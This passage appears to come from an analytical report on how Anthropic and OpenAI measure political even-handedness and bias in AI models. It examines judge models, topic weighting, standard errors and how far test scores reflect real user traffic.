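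Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether one of the model's two replies is better or both are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half, and the score is the percentage of such pairs. Separate scores cover refusals and whether replies acknowledge opposing views.

Because the pairs present every topic from both sides, the test can't favour one side by including more of its statements, but the score still depends on the mix of topics. Suppose a model favours one side in 30 per cent of pairs on immigration and 2 per cent of all other pairs. If immigration accounts for 5 of the 150 topics, the model scores about 97 per cent. But if a quarter of users' political requests concern immigration, the model is even-handed in only 91 per cent of all their political requests. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics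 by their importance to the public, but says it had no such weights and counted all pairs equally.

The first published scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. If all 1,350 pairs were independent, a score of 95 per cent would have a standard error of 0.6 points. If the nine pairs on a topic always had the same result, there would be only 150 independent observations, and the standard error would be 1.8 points. The true standard error is probably in between. Anthropic treats the top four models as similar, which seems right. The choice of topics within such a list can't explain a score as low as Llama 4's.

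Changing the judge changes few of the judgements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of individual pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent. The agreement with GPT-5 is the more useful check because GPT-5 is from a different model family, and Anand found that judges from different families disagree about twice as much as judges from the same family.

Anthropic has kept using the test. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, on a test with the same numbers of pairs, topics and task types. Anthropic says the improvement came from two kinds of request, those for humorous stories that argue a political position and those that ask the model to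 convince the user of one.

This shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. The rise of 3.4 points corresponds to about 46 pairs. If the two kinds of request are two of the nine task types, each with 150 pairs, the model improved by about 15 points on those 300 pairs, which make up 22 per cent of the test. If such requests make up 2 per cent of what users ask, the average user's benefit is 0.3 points. Zu's finding that political use is mostly practical suggests that the real share is small, though the improvement may still matter to people who make such requests.

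A fixed public test also becomes less informative if developers adjust their models to it, deliberately or not. Land and Bikel found one grading model that agreed with 78 per cent of the faulty answer keys on certain public tests, compared with 38 per cent for similar models, which suggests its training had fitted those tests too closely. Writing new pairs on newly drawn topics for each release would show whether an improvement extends beyond the published set.

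OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main American parties and from prominent cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. Party platforms are a defensible source, but using them gives the parties some control over which topics are tested, much as they control the agenda in a legislature. An issue that both parties prefer to avoid will be missing unless the designers add it.

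Each topic in OpenAI's test has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 Thinking scores the replies from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and presenting political opinions as the model's own. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect.

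Two fifths of the prompts are therefore charged, although OpenAI reports that typical use resembles the milder ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model scores 0.02 on the milder prompts and 0.15 on the charged ones. Its average on the test is 0.072, but if only 2 per cent of real political prompts are charged, its average in use is about 0.023. The equal split makes sense for a stress test, but the overall average doesn't describe any particular group of users. OpenAI also reports results by type of prompt, so readers can see how scores differ between milder and charged prompts.

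OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, which outside researchers can't do. It estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all responses show signs of political bias. This comes closest to sampling from the target population, but the estimate covers every kind of response, including recipes and computer code. If 3.9 per cent of responses were political, as in Zu's conversations, up to 0.26 per cent of the political ones could be biased. If only 0.1 per cent of responses answered politically slanted questions, up to 10 per cent of those could be biased. A rate for political requests alone would be far more useful.

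In October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still referred readers to the test from the previous autumn and gave no new topics or scores. Anthropic has published its prompts and its instructions to the judge, so anyone can reweight its topics, add missing ones or rescore a model on random subsets. Only OpenAI can repeat the analysis of its traffic, but it could publish the mix of political topics it found there, which would make the result much easier to interpret.
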